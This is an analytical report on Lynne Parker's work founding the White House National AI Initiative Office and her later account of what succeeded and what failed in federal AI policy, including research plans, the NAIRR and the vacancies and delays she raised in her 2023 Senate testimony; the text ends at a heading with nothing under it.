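# Lynne Parker's lessons from founding the White House National AI Initiative Office

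## What was the National AI Initiative Office, and what was Parker's part in it?

The National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO) is a unit of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. It coordinates federal agencies' work in AI research, education, workforce training and outreach. Congress called for the office in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on January 1, 2021. OSTP set it up on January 12, in the last days of the first Trump administration, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). Its first director was Lynne Parker, a roboticist at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. She had worked on AI policy at OSTP since 2018 and ran the office under Trump and then Biden until August 2022.

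### Why federal AI work needs coordinating

No single US department is in charge of AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and a network of AI research institutes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on technical standards. The Departments of Defense and Energy have research programs. Regulators must decide how existing rules apply to companies that use AI, and most agencies now use some AI in their daily work. Each agency has its own mission and budget, so its head has little reason to check whether another agency is building the same dataset, or whether both are waiting for someone else to build it.

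In her written *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (2023) to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Parker gave examples of the government's own uses of AI: processing paperwork, answering the public through chatbots, detecting cyberattacks, controlling access to sensitive facilities, predicting the paths of hurricanes, and mapping forests. Many of these don't affect anyone's rights, but others might, and she told the senators that this variety makes it difficult to design one flexible approach to governing them all. Federal Times (2023), reporting on the hearing, contrasted law enforcement with administrative tasks. Reported uses have since grown quickly, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 across the 11 agencies covered in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for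 Congress.

The number of rules has also grown. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten bodies that oversee or advise on the work, including the NAIIO. Agencies can lose track of their obligations. According to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, some told GAO's auditors that they had not known they counted as implementing agencies under a Trump executive order on AI, and so were unsure what they had to do. GAO wanted OSTP to inform them, and OSTP responded by citing the order. Someone whose job is to keep agencies informed could prevent this mundane kind of failure without special powers.

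### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defense authorization law. The Act's text, now in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), sets four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The president carries out the initiative through the office, the heads of agencies and an interagency committee. The initiative expires on January 1, 2031, ten years after the Act took effect.

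When the office launched, the White House said Congress was writing into law what the administration had begun by executive action. This included the five priorities of the American AI Initiative, which Trump had created by executive order in 2019, and the Select Committee on AI, formed in 2018 and made up of senior officials from several agencies. It also included the research institutes, regular updates to the national research plan and a yearly tally of AI research spending. Congress added a framework for assessing the risks of AI and a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers. Putting the work into statute meant that the next president, who would be inaugurated eight days after OSTP opened the office, could not undo it with a signature, as he could an executive order.

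Under section 9412 of Title 15, the director of the office has four duties:

1. to give technical and administrative support to the interagency committee and to an outside advisory committee;
2. to serve as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits, professional societies and state governments;
3. to conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations;
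4. to promote agencies' access to the technologies, good practices and expertise that come out of the initiative.

Under the same section, the OSTP director establishes the office and appoints its head, with no Senate vote. Congress required "sufficient staff" without giving a number, and allowed some of them to be detailees, people on temporary loan from other agencies. The section specifies no sum of money. Each year the OSTP director must estimate what the work will cost and send Congress that estimate with an agreed summary of each agency's contribution. The office therefore has to rely partly on the agencies it coordinates for people and money.

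Congress gave the more important tasks to the interagency committee, and the Select Committee took on that role. The OSTP director co-chairs it with an official from Commerce, NSF or Energy, who changes every year. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan for AI, with goals and ways of measuring progress, and must update it at least every three years. It also proposes a coordinated AI budget each year and reports to Congress on spending. The Select Committee also oversaw the NAIIO, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a bulletin from a society of AI researchers.

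By law, then, Parker's office was closer to a secretariat than a headquarters. In its launch statement, the White House described a broader role, calling the office the "central hub" of federal AI work and charging it with overseeing and implementing the national strategy. Neither task is among the four legal duties. To achieve anything beyond those duties, the director would have to rely on OSTP's standing in the White House and on agencies' willingness to cooperate.

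### Convening agencies and directing them

Nothing in section 9412 lets the director order an agency to do anything. The director can call a meeting, circulate a draft or tell one agency what another is doing, but an agency head who disagrees can carry on as before. The fourth duty comes closest to addressing agencies' own use of AI, but its main verb is "promote." Congress set a stricter limit for intelligence work, barring the initiative from directing or interfering with operations.

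Parker wrote in her testimony that the office coordinates research, education, workforce development and outreach. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of government, has an AI Center of Excellence that helps agencies adopt the technology. She told the senators that neither body had the role of leading agencies in the practical governance and use of AI. GAO describes the initiative more loosely, as a way to guide agencies' use of AI, but the office can guide that use only through its duty to promote it.

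The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), by contrast, oversees agencies' performance, procurement, finances and information technology, and can issue policy that they must follow. In a separate law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write the rules for agencies' use of AI. The U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave OMB 270 days from December 27, 2020, to send a memorandum on the subject to the head of every agency. OMB had to coordinate with the OSTP director in drafting the memorandum but had the authority to issue it, and did so in March 2024.

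OMB's memorandum told agencies to stop using AI that did not comply with its risk management practices, an order the NAIIO had no power to give. A commenter doubted that OMB had the authority either. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the reply to public comments published with the memorandum, cited the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and OMB's longstanding power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and technology. The memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems. Some commenters also urged OMB to tie budget approvals to compliance, but it declined to commit to that in advance.

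OSTP staff did have one indirect route to binding rules, which was to draft something for the president to sign. Before the office opened, Parker led the interagency committee that drafted Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, according to FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*. In that order, Trump set principles for the government's use of AI and required agencies, with exceptions for defense, intelligence and independent regulators, to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Parker therefore shaped what agencies had to do, but the authority was the president's, OMB again had to write the detailed guidance, and the order's force after signing depended on how much the next administration cared about it.

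### Parker's career in government

Parker came to policy from research. She took her doctorate in computer science at MIT, began her career at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and taught at the University of Tennessee for more than 20 years, as FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step down* noted when she left OSTP. Her public posts run as follows:

- 2015 to 2016: division director for Information and Intelligent Systems at NSF.
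- 2016: joint leader of the first federal AI research plan, under Obama, according to Federal News Network.
- August 2018: start at OSTP, a date that comes from Reilly (2021), in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*. Her first post there was assistant director for AI.
- November 2019: deputy US chief technology officer.
- January 2021: founding director of the NAIIO. She kept the deputy post alongside it, as FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reported.
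- August 2022: departure from OSTP and return to the University of Tennessee, where she went on to direct the AI for Tennessee Initiative.
- January 2025: return from retirement to OSTP, in the second Trump administration, where she served as principal deputy director.
- August 2025: second departure. She was "passing the torch," she wrote in a post that MeriTalk quoted, and going back to retirement.

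Accounts of Parker's first departure differ on its date and on how long she had served. In her own announcement, which FedScoop quoted, she said she was finishing six years of federal service that week, two at NSF and four at OSTP. Federal News Network gives seven years, perhaps because it counted from 2015 to 2022 without subtracting the gap between the two posts. Her own count is the one to use. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker proposes council to oversee and coordinate govt use of AI*, a report on the 2023 hearing, says she was in office until October 2022. This looks like a mistake, since MeriTalk and Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan* both give August. The OECD's outdated profile, *Lynne Parker*, still gives her title as director, although Karen Kornbluh later held the job, until January 2025, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*.

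Throughout her first four years at OSTP, Parker was on loan from the university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows universities and state governments to lend staff to federal agencies. An OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that Congress had meant the office to work this way, with experts in fast-changing fields coming in for short stints. The arrangement put a working AI researcher in charge of AI coordination, but it also meant the founding director was almost certain to leave within a few years. When Parker testified in May 2023, nine months after she left, nobody had replaced her.

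### Where her lessons come from

Parker could speak more freely in some of the sources for her views than in others. As she left the office, she gave interviews to Federal News Network and to MIT Technology Review, whose report was summarized by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. These interviews are good evidence of what she was proud of and which projects were still under way. They are weak evidence of failure, because an official in post speaks for an administration and cannot easily criticize the president's priorities, or OMB, whose cooperation the office needed. Her tone became more critical after she left. In 2022 she told Federal News Network that agencies were putting the ideas in the government's AI reports into practice. In 2023, speaking from Tennessee, she told FedScoop that the agencies' inventories of AI uses were "spotty".

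Parker's fullest and most careful statement is her Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, in which she made ten recommendations and noted that the opinions were hers alone. The committee's subject that day was AI in government, so she wrote mainly about how agencies use AI and much less about research, which had been central to her old job. Her spoken answers at the hearing were blunter, but short. Her later talks, in Tennessee and elsewhere, can add reasons and examples that the testimony had no room for, though hindsight and the audience may have shaped what she said. In all these sources Parker is judging work that she helped to design, and in 2025 she returned to the same White House office. Her admissions of failure can therefore be trusted more on their own than her reports of success, which need support from agencies' records or outside auditors.

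## What did Parker say had worked?

### Research plans

As she was leaving OSTP in August 2022, Parker told Federal News Network that the 2019 update of the federal AI research plan had "kicked off a lot of federal and national activity in AI." She had helped write that update and had co-led work on the first plan in 2016. The plan sets priorities for AI research across the government. Federal News Network lists seven: long-term research, human-AI collaboration, ethics, safety and security, shared data and test environments, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the research workforce.

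The plan comes with no money, and agencies don't have to follow it. It is useful because it is public and has the White House behind it. An official who wants to pay for a shared dataset can point to the relevant priority when asking for a budget, and people in other agencies can see that they should talk to that official. Parker's evidence that agencies acted on the plans was fairly general. She said they had become better able to use AI, and the government's AI website then listed more than 20 strategy documents. But an agency can publish a strategy and do little about it, and the published interview contains no example of an agency starting a project because of the plan. The AI Research Institutes and NAIRR support her case because both fit the plan's priorities closely, but Congress backed both in the 2020 Act, so it is hard to say how much the plan itself contributed.

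The plan lasted, and the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations each issued a version. Parker expected the Biden administration's update by the end of 2022, but OSTP released it in May 2023, a week after her Senate testimony. The update kept the earlier priorities and added one on international collaboration.

### Continuity between Trump and Biden

Parker has said that she found the Trump and Biden administrations more alike than different on AI, and that she hoped her legacy would be nonpartisan science. According to Reilly, she made a similar point at a Fortune conference in November 2021, while still in office, saying that most AI legislation had the support of both parties in both chambers of Congress. Some politicians worried more about harm from AI and others about losing its benefits, but she thought people across the political spectrum saw the need to balance the two.

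Her claim is easiest to believe about research money and training, which few politicians oppose. On other matters, Biden's team did change the emphasis. One of Parker's first tasks under Biden was to adapt to an administration more concerned about biased or faulty AI, according to an early profile, WNKY's *Biden's AI czar focuses on societal risks, preventing harm*. The reasons for the programs changed more from one president to the next than the programs did. In a White House post in May 2022, Parker argued for NAIRR partly by warning that a narrow group of researchers could build systems that perpetuate bias and inequality. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported NAIRR, but it called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

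Some Republicans in Congress have also stressed the continuity. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte of California compared the Action Plan with the December 2024 report of the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which he had led with the Democrat Ted Lieu. In a statement published by the House Science Committee, Obernolte said many of the report's 89 recommendations matched the plan, including more computing power for researchers and AI education in schools. This is decent evidence for Parker's view, though some of the same people were also involved. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, was running OSTP by 2025, and Parker was its principal deputy director when the White House released the plan.

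Budgets are a harder test of the agreement between parties that Parker described, which has been more dependable in Congress than in the White House. In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the administration asked for about $3.96 billion in discretionary funds for the agency, 55 percent less than the $8.75 billion that Congress had approved for 2026. AI was among the favored subjects, at $655 million, but the request would still shrink the agency that pays for much of AI research. Trump had also proposed deep cuts to science agencies for 2026, and Congress largely refused. The House passed the compromise spending bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

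### The AI Research Institutes

NSF's National AI Research Institutes bring university teams together to work on a broad problem, such as using AI in farming. A typical award is about $20 million over five years, and other parts of government and some companies share the cost. Federal News Network reported that by August 2022 the partners included the Department of Homeland Security, an Agriculture Department research agency, Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture. Total investment had reached $360 million, and the institutes covered 40 states and the District of Columbia. That is enough for 18 institutes at $20 million each, so the 40 states must include every state with a participating organization.

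Parker told Federal News Network that the institutes were very good for US competitiveness because they brought together experts and students from many disciplines. They are also an example of useful coordination between agencies. The Agriculture Department has problems that AI might help with, and NSF knows how to judge AI research proposals. By funding an institute together, they avoid setting up separate programs that compete for the same researchers.

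The program has continued under both parties. NSF announced seven more institutes in 2023, under Biden, and another $100 million for institutes in 2025, under Trump. Its 2027 request includes almost $200 million for research centers, which covers the institutes as well as centers for quantum computing and materials science. The institutes have political support and wide reach, but Parker's figures covered only money and geography, so they don't show whether the institutes made the United States more competitive. To judge that, one would want to know what the institutes discovered and where their students went to work.

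In the same interview, Parker also called a smaller program for bringing talent into government "very successful," again without giving numbers. The General Services Administration had added an AI track to its Presidential Innovation Fellows, who come from companies and universities to work in agencies for a limited time.

### Why Parker wanted a National AI Research Resource

NAIRR was the largest project Parker left unfinished. Her argument for it began with the cost of research, since advanced AI work often needs a great deal of computing power and data. Large technology companies and rich universities have these, but most other researchers don't, so a capable professor or student elsewhere may never get to test an idea. In her May 2022 post, Parker called this a "resource divide" and warned that it was limiting the range of people and ideas in the field.

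She thought this hurt the country in two ways. It lost the contributions of talented people, which weakened its lead in research. It also got worse AI, because developers with similar backgrounds could overlook ways their systems might harm other people. The argument about lost talent is stronger, since a researcher without computing power can't run a large experiment. Giving universities more computers would do less to reduce bias in commercial products, because companies would still decide what to build and sell, but it could help outside researchers find such problems.

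The Biden administration set up a task force in June 2021, as the National AI Initiative Act required, and Parker co-led it with NSF. Congress had asked for a plan, so the task force had no computers to distribute. In its first year it held seven public meetings, heard from 39 experts and considered 84 written responses from the public. It sent an interim report to the president and Congress in May 2022, then invited comments on it until June 30 and scheduled a public listening session.

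The task force proposed a federated system, in which NAIRR would give researchers access to computers, datasets and test facilities owned by different government and private organizations, along with training and expert help. This let the task force build on what agencies already had. It also made NAIRR another coordination problem, because the owners would have to agree on who gets access and on what terms.

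One worry about a design like this is that technology companies could see the data of researchers who use their machines. In reply, Parker's post offered general assurances that researchers would get access "in a manner that protects privacy" and that the task force was designing in protections for privacy and civil liberties. Those aims are sensible, but contracts and technical controls would still have to determine what a cloud company's staff could see and what the company could do with the data. At the Fortune conference, Parker had praised privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of methods for using data while protecting the people it describes. She was discussing competition with China, but the same methods could help here.

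### NAIRR after Parker

The task force published its final report in January 2023, five months after Parker left OSTP. It estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years. Congress did not provide anything close to that amount, and NSF instead began a pilot with other agencies and companies in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years and give researchers computing power, data, software and training.

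The pilot outlived that schedule. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators, from all 50 states. These numbers support Parker's belief that many researchers outside the richest institutions wanted such help. They are less informative about how much computing power each project received, which matters because a small allocation may be enough for teaching but not for training a large model.

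In September 2026, NSF moved to make the arrangement more permanent by announcing a NAIRR Operations Center, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single online portal, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term system. Bruch reports that the award is worth $35 million over five years. A month earlier, NSF had launched a separate $100 million program for regional AI infrastructure, starting with ten hubs that it will encourage to connect with national resources (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

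Parker's idea has gained acceptance, but all of this is much smaller than what the task force had in mind. Its estimate works out to more than $430 million a year. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside $30 million for the pilot in 2026, which is about 7 percent of that amount. The real gap is somewhat narrower, because companies and other agencies also contribute to the pilot and the regional hubs have their own money.

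Nor has Congress yet written NAIRR into law. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and it has come close before:

- **September 2024:** the House Science Committee approved it along with eight other AI bills, Axios reported.
- **December 2024:** a Senate committee sent its version, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and for other purposes* (2024), to the full Senate. The session of Congress ended a few weeks later, and both bills died with it.
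- **March 2025:** Obernolte introduced the House bill again. It has since gained 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).
- **April 2026:** two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a matching bill, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2026).
- **June 2026:** the House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to 0.

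The full House had not voted on the bill as of early September 2026, according to LegiScan. Under the text before the House Science Committee in June, NSF's director would oversee NAIRR and coordinate with the interagency committee established under the 2020 Act to set it up. Researchers and educators would get resources from federal agencies, state governments and organizations outside government, much as Parker's task force had proposed. Until a bill passes, NAIRR depends on yearly spending decisions and on NSF's continued interest.

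### Governing AI by the risk of each use

Parker's other main success was an approach to governance that judges an AI system by its use and what could go wrong. At the Fortune conference, she applied this to explanations. She said people may need to know how a system reached a decision that affects someone's life or civil rights, but a less thorough explanation could be enough where the stakes are lower. She compared such systems to medical treatments that doctors know work but don't fully understand. Requiring a full explanation everywhere could also mean using less accurate systems, since Reilly reports that Parker thought the more accurate ones were often harder to understand.

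The NIST AI Risk Management Framework turns this idea into a method. Congress asked for it in the 2020 Act, and NIST spent about 18 months gathering comments, holding workshops and publishing drafts before it released the final version in January 2023. More than 240 organizations contributed. The framework divides the work into four parts:

1. *Govern*: decide who in the organization is responsible for the risks of AI.
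2. *Map*: work out where and how people will use the system, and whom it could harm.
3. *Measure*: test the system and track the risks.
4. *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, and what to do about them.

An organization can therefore use the same method for a chatbot and a medical device and end up with very different safeguards. Companies probably found the result easier to accept because it was drafted openly and is voluntary. Being voluntary is also its main weakness, since a careless organization can ignore it. Parker later asked Congress to require federal agencies to use it.

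Parker's views on regulation were more cautious than the headlines suggested. She praised the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, as "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider." The headline on Reilly's article was that the United States "should model Europe's approach to regulation", and ASME told engineers in *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities* that she had discussed how the country could follow the EU. Reilly also writes that she called a vision similar to the EU's data protection law "a must", but the quotation that follows is about avoiding a patchwork of rules and working with other democracies. She argued that good regulation could help innovation, because people won't use technology they don't trust.

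In October 2022, two months after leaving office, Parker said at a Nextgov event that a single approach that treats all AI the same "won't work," MeriTalk reported. She wanted regulators to decide what rules AI needed in the areas they already oversaw. She had also discussed regulation with MIT Technology Review in August, but IAPP's notice of that interview doesn't include her position.

These remarks are in some tension, because leaving the rules to each regulator could produce the patchwork Parker had warned about in 2021. A shared framework could avoid this, since regulators could assess risk the same way and still write different rules for medicine and banking. The EU's law also sorts AI by the risk of its use, so Parker and the Europeans agreed on much and differed mainly on whether one law should cover every sector.

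At the October event, Parker also defended the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had just published. The Blueprint had no legal force, but she expected a "ripple effect" as companies and agencies adopted its suggestions. The research plans had relied on the same kind of influence. Such influence costs little and needs no vote in Congress, but it weakens when a new president has different priorities.

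### What Parker took to Tennessee

Back at the University of Tennessee, Parker directed the AI Tennessee Initiative, which aims to make the university and the state leaders in a data-based economy. In October 2022 she discussed the move with Kratsios, then a managing director at Scale AI. According to Scale AI's summary of their talk, *The Future of AI in America* (2022), she called for more federal research, better ways of attracting AI experts to government and more engagement across national and international borders. She again recommended governing AI by risk. The summary attributes that approach to the "NIST National AI Initiative Act," a name that seems to mix up NIST's framework and the law that called for it. Parker also argued for regional policies to spread the benefits of AI in jobs, healthcare and education.

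Parker said in Tennessee Tech's *Alumni Q&A* (2023) that the state had "pockets of excellence" but lacked leadership with a view of the whole. She later made a similar complaint about the federal government, that nobody was leading its use of AI. The Tennessee initiative would bring together universities, companies and community groups and find investments that could help both research and training. In effect, she was setting up another coordinating office, on a smaller scale where the people involved could more easily know one another.

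Parker gave more detail to a business group in Knoxville in February 2024 (Biefeldt, 2024, *Lynne Parker plans to level up Tennessee's approach to artificial intelligence*). She wanted the state to start with industries where it was already strong, such as manufacturing and transportation. She also wanted AI courses in every field of study. The university had begun an introductory course, AI 101, in the fall of 2023, and she hoped to add an "Applied AI" degree that students could combine with any other major. A marketing student, for example, could learn how to use AI in marketing. Unlike NAIRR, which was meant to help people who already do research, these courses were for students who may never do any.

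Parker gave a public lecture in Oak Ridge to about 125 people on jobs, privacy, discrimination and how Tennessee could prepare for AI. The abstract published by Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory has little on federal strategy, but it includes education and workforce training, which she had also listed among the aims of the national policies she worked on in Washington.

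## What did Parker say had gone wrong?

At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on May 16, 2023, Parker said that her old job was vacant, a memorandum was late, nobody was in charge of how agencies used AI, and the government had too few people who understood it. The hearing drew less attention than another Senate hearing that day, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the government to step in to reduce the risks of powerful AI.

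### The empty director's post

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, began by asking Parker about the director's post at the NAIIO, which had been vacant for nine months. According to Manchester Ink Link, Parker said it was imperative to have someone there to respond to concerns about AI and start new initiatives. She said the "leadership vacuum" had contributed to problems in "being able to implement good policies that are in place." Parker had helped write several of those policies, so she had some stake in calling them good.

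Her written statement doesn't mention the vacancy, so she might not have raised it if Hassan hadn't asked. But FedScoop reports that she also complained of a "lack of leadership and prioritization" on AI when she argued that every agency should have a chief AI officer, an official responsible for its AI strategy and use of AI.

The office did have some senior people by then, and OSTP had already filled one of the two jobs Parker had held at once. Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became deputy US chief technology officer for policy in March 2023, according to Cooper (2023), in *Deirdre Mulligan Named OSTP Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Policy*. MeriTalk described her as Parker's successor in that post and the principal adviser to the NAIIO. About a month earlier, Mark Latonero had arrived on loan from NIST to be the office's deputy director,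 a new position, as MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office* reported. Mulligan and Latonero could presumably keep the office's routine work going, but a deputy on loan from one agency is poorly placed to press the leaders of another to do something they would rather put off.

Wade Shen, who had run AI programs at the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, filled the vacancy later in 2023, though the exact date is uncertain. Axios (2023) described him on August 17 as a deputy chief technology officer working under Mulligan. OSTP (2023) listed him as director of the NAIIO on October 2, and BIO's *Wade Shen*, a conference biography, confirms that he held the job. The post was therefore empty for between nine and 14 months. Mulligan later became director, according to an archived White House page, and Karen Kornbluh followed her, staying until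 January 2025. The office had three directors in at most 20 months, so filling the post did not give it steady leadership.

Other technology jobs at the White House were empty too. By August 2023, Biden had still not nominated a US chief technology officer. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023) reported that Alexander Macgillivray, who had effectively been doing the job, left in June. Biden had also nominated nobody for OSTP's four associate director positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). The NAIIO post, however, needed no Senate vote. Money may have contributed to that vacancy, since OSTP has long borrowed staff from elsewhere to have more people than its budget covers.

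### OMB's missing guidance

In her written statement, Parker put more weight on the lack of OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and Executive Order 13960 both required this guidance, but by May 2023 OMB had not released even a draft. Parker wrote that this was slowing the responsible adoption of AI across the government.

An agency that wants to use AI to help process grant applications, for example, has to decide how to test the system, who must approve it and what to demand from the company selling it. Without common rules, each agency has to work this out for itself, and a cautious one may decide to wait. But Parker gave no example of a project that had stalled for this reason, and agencies were using AI anyway. Twenty departments and agencies had published inventories of their AI uses by May 10, 2023. The missing guidance may have held back careful agencies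 more than careless ones.

Parker was "heartened" that the White House had promised, 12 days before the hearing, to release draft guidance for public comment that summer. She also thought agencies could start without it by assessing each use of AI with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published that January. If she was right, the missing guidance had become a weaker excuse for doing nothing, though agencies would still have lacked rules on what to do when they found a serious risk.

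### Nobody in charge of agencies' use of AI

Parker said a central body should keep the guidance up to date, help agencies apply it, oversee the AI use case inventories and learn from them. In 2023 several organizations did parts of this work. The council of agencies' chief information officers had written instructions for the inventories, and the General Services Administration (GSA) ran a "community of practice," a network for sharing experience across agencies. But nobody, including the GSA's AI center and the NAIIO, had the job of leading agencies in their everyday use of AI.

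The inventories show why this mattered. If ten agencies each list a tool for sorting paperwork, someone should ask whether they could share one, or at least compare what went wrong. But no agency had much reason to read the others' lists, and it wasn't clear who should follow up with an agency whose list was sparse. In her written testimony, Parker said many agencies had complied with the order and that their uses of AI were becoming "increasingly transparent." She was more critical when speaking to FedScoop that year, using the word "spotty." The two descriptions could both be accurate, because an agency can publish an inventory on time but leave a lot out of it.

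Parker told the senators that a central body was badly needed because agencies' missions are so varied. But the more agencies differ, the harder it is for a single body to give them useful advice, since a rule that suits hurricane forecasting may be useless for checking who enters a secure building. This is presumably part of why she wanted chief AI officers inside the agencies as well as a council to bring them together.

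This complaint is in tension with the one about the vacancy. If the NAIIO had never been responsible for leading agencies' use of AI, a new director would not have been either. A director might have helped by calling agencies together and pressing OMB, which had to coordinate with OSTP on the guidance. But the gap Parker described came from how Congress had divided the work, and OSTP could not close it by hiring someone.

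### Too few people who understood AI

"We desperately need to work on getting more expertise into government," Parker told the committee, as MeriTalk reported. Agencies lacked people who could build, buy or manage AI systems. In the 2020 Act, Congress had told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, to create or update an occupational series for AI and to estimate how many AI workers agencies would need over the next two and five years. Both tasks were due in July 2022, but neither was finished by the hearing. OPM did not immediately answer when Federal Times asked about the timetable for the occupational series.

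An occupational series is a federal job classification that agencies use to define, advertise and fill a type of post. Without one for AI, a manager has to fit the job into a category designed for something else, and the staff who screen applications may look for the wrong qualifications. Parker added that few colleges then offered degrees in AI, so agencies could not simply look for the right degree. A series would describe the skills to look for instead.

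That only helps if skilled people want the jobs. In his testimony at the same hearing, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) cited figures showing that 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry, 28 percent into universities and less than 2 percent into government. These figures probably overstate the shortage, because much of the work of buying and overseeing AI doesn't require a doctorate. Ho's other evidence is harder to dismiss, and it concerns a problem that a new job classification would not have solved. He described a Stanford PhD student who became so frustrated with an agency's decades-old software and lack of advanced computing that the student gave up on government and went back to industry.

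As a quick remedy, Parker recommended borrowing people through the Presidential Innovation Fellows program and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law under which the University of Tennessee had lent her to OSTP. Borrowing is faster than ordinary hiring and brings in people who might never apply for a permanent post. But borrowed experts return to their home institutions, as Parker had, and someone then has to replace them.

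### How much can the vacancy explain?

The leadership vacuum Parker mentioned doesn't fully explain the missed legal deadlines. Congress's 270-day limit made OMB's guidance due on September 23, 2021, almost 11 months before Parker left office. By the hearing the guidance was nearly 20 months late, and more than half of that delay had built up while the NAIIO had a director. OPM missed its July 2022 deadline only about a month before she left, so most of its delay fell during the vacancy, but the vacancy can't explain why OPM had failed to finish in the year and a half before.

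An empty post may well have lengthened both delays, and Parker claimed only that it had "contributed." The dates don't show that she was at fault, since she couldn't give orders to OMB or OPM. She didn't say why the agencies were late, but in her written statement she urged each of them to "prioritize and adequately resource" the work, which suggests she thought it had been a low priority and short of staff.

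The Stanford study *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* gives broader evidence. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho published it in late 2022, a few months after Parker left. They examined how far federal agencies had carried out their duties under the AI in Government Act and two Trump executive orders, from 2019 and 2020. As Ho told the senators, 88 percent of agencies had failed to submit plans identifying their authority to regulate AI and ways to promote its responsible use. Agencies had also been inconsistent in publishing their inventories.

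The study supports Parker's general point that the government had adopted policies and then not carried them out, but it gives less support to her explanation. It came out so soon after her departure that many of the failures must have begun while she was still director. The 88 percent figure also covers only one duty and doesn't show why agencies neglected it. Some may have regulated little that involved AI and seen no point in writing a plan. Others may not have known they had to, since GAO's auditors later found that kind of confusion. If ignorance was common, the lack of a coordinating body probably did more harm than the lack of a director.

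### What the other witnesses feared

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), lists Parker as one of five witnesses. Ho, who sat on the committee that advises the NAIIO, thought the hardest problem was getting technical talent into government. "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI," he told the Senate committee. He and Parker agreed on a lot, including the need for chief AI officers and a properly staffed White House, so they differed mainly on what mattered most. Ho's ranking seems right for an agency with no AI experts at all, because a chief AI officer with nobody to supervise can do little beyond writing a strategy. Parker's concern about who sets priorities becomes more important once an agency has some experts.

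Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, said agencies had trouble hiring, managing and keeping people with advanced technical skills. He said his "number one priority" was for agencies to disclose when AI has affected a decision that officials would normally make using their own judgment. But he thought this would work only if agencies had skilled staff. Officials who don't understand a system can't say much about whether it was right, even if they disclose that it exists.

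Parker, Ho and Ariga were mostly concerned with helping the government use AI well. Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, described how automated systems can harm the people they make decisions about. His example was technology that cuts support for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for those with low incomes, by formula and without review by a benefits officer. The harm in that case did not come from slow adoption. Parker's approach would mark such a system as high-risk, because it affects access to essential services, and require extra safeguards. That would be an improvement, but states run Medicaid under federal rules, so a council of federal officials could reach such systems only indirectly.

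Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, raised a more basic objection. According to Sawlani, who summarized the hearing for a software industry association, Paul said agencies had long used early AI systems to secretly monitor Americans, especially political activists on the left and right. He feared that more powerful systems would help the government censor people in the name of fighting misinformation. If he was right, better coordination and more skilled staff could make matters worse by making surveillance more efficient. Parker's proposals don't really address this. Public inventories can expose some misuse, but defense and intelligence agencies don't have to publish them. A federal privacy law might go further. Ho, Ariga and the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, all supported one at the hearing, but Parker did not include one in her ten recommendations.

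### Why Parker had sounded more hopeful in 2022

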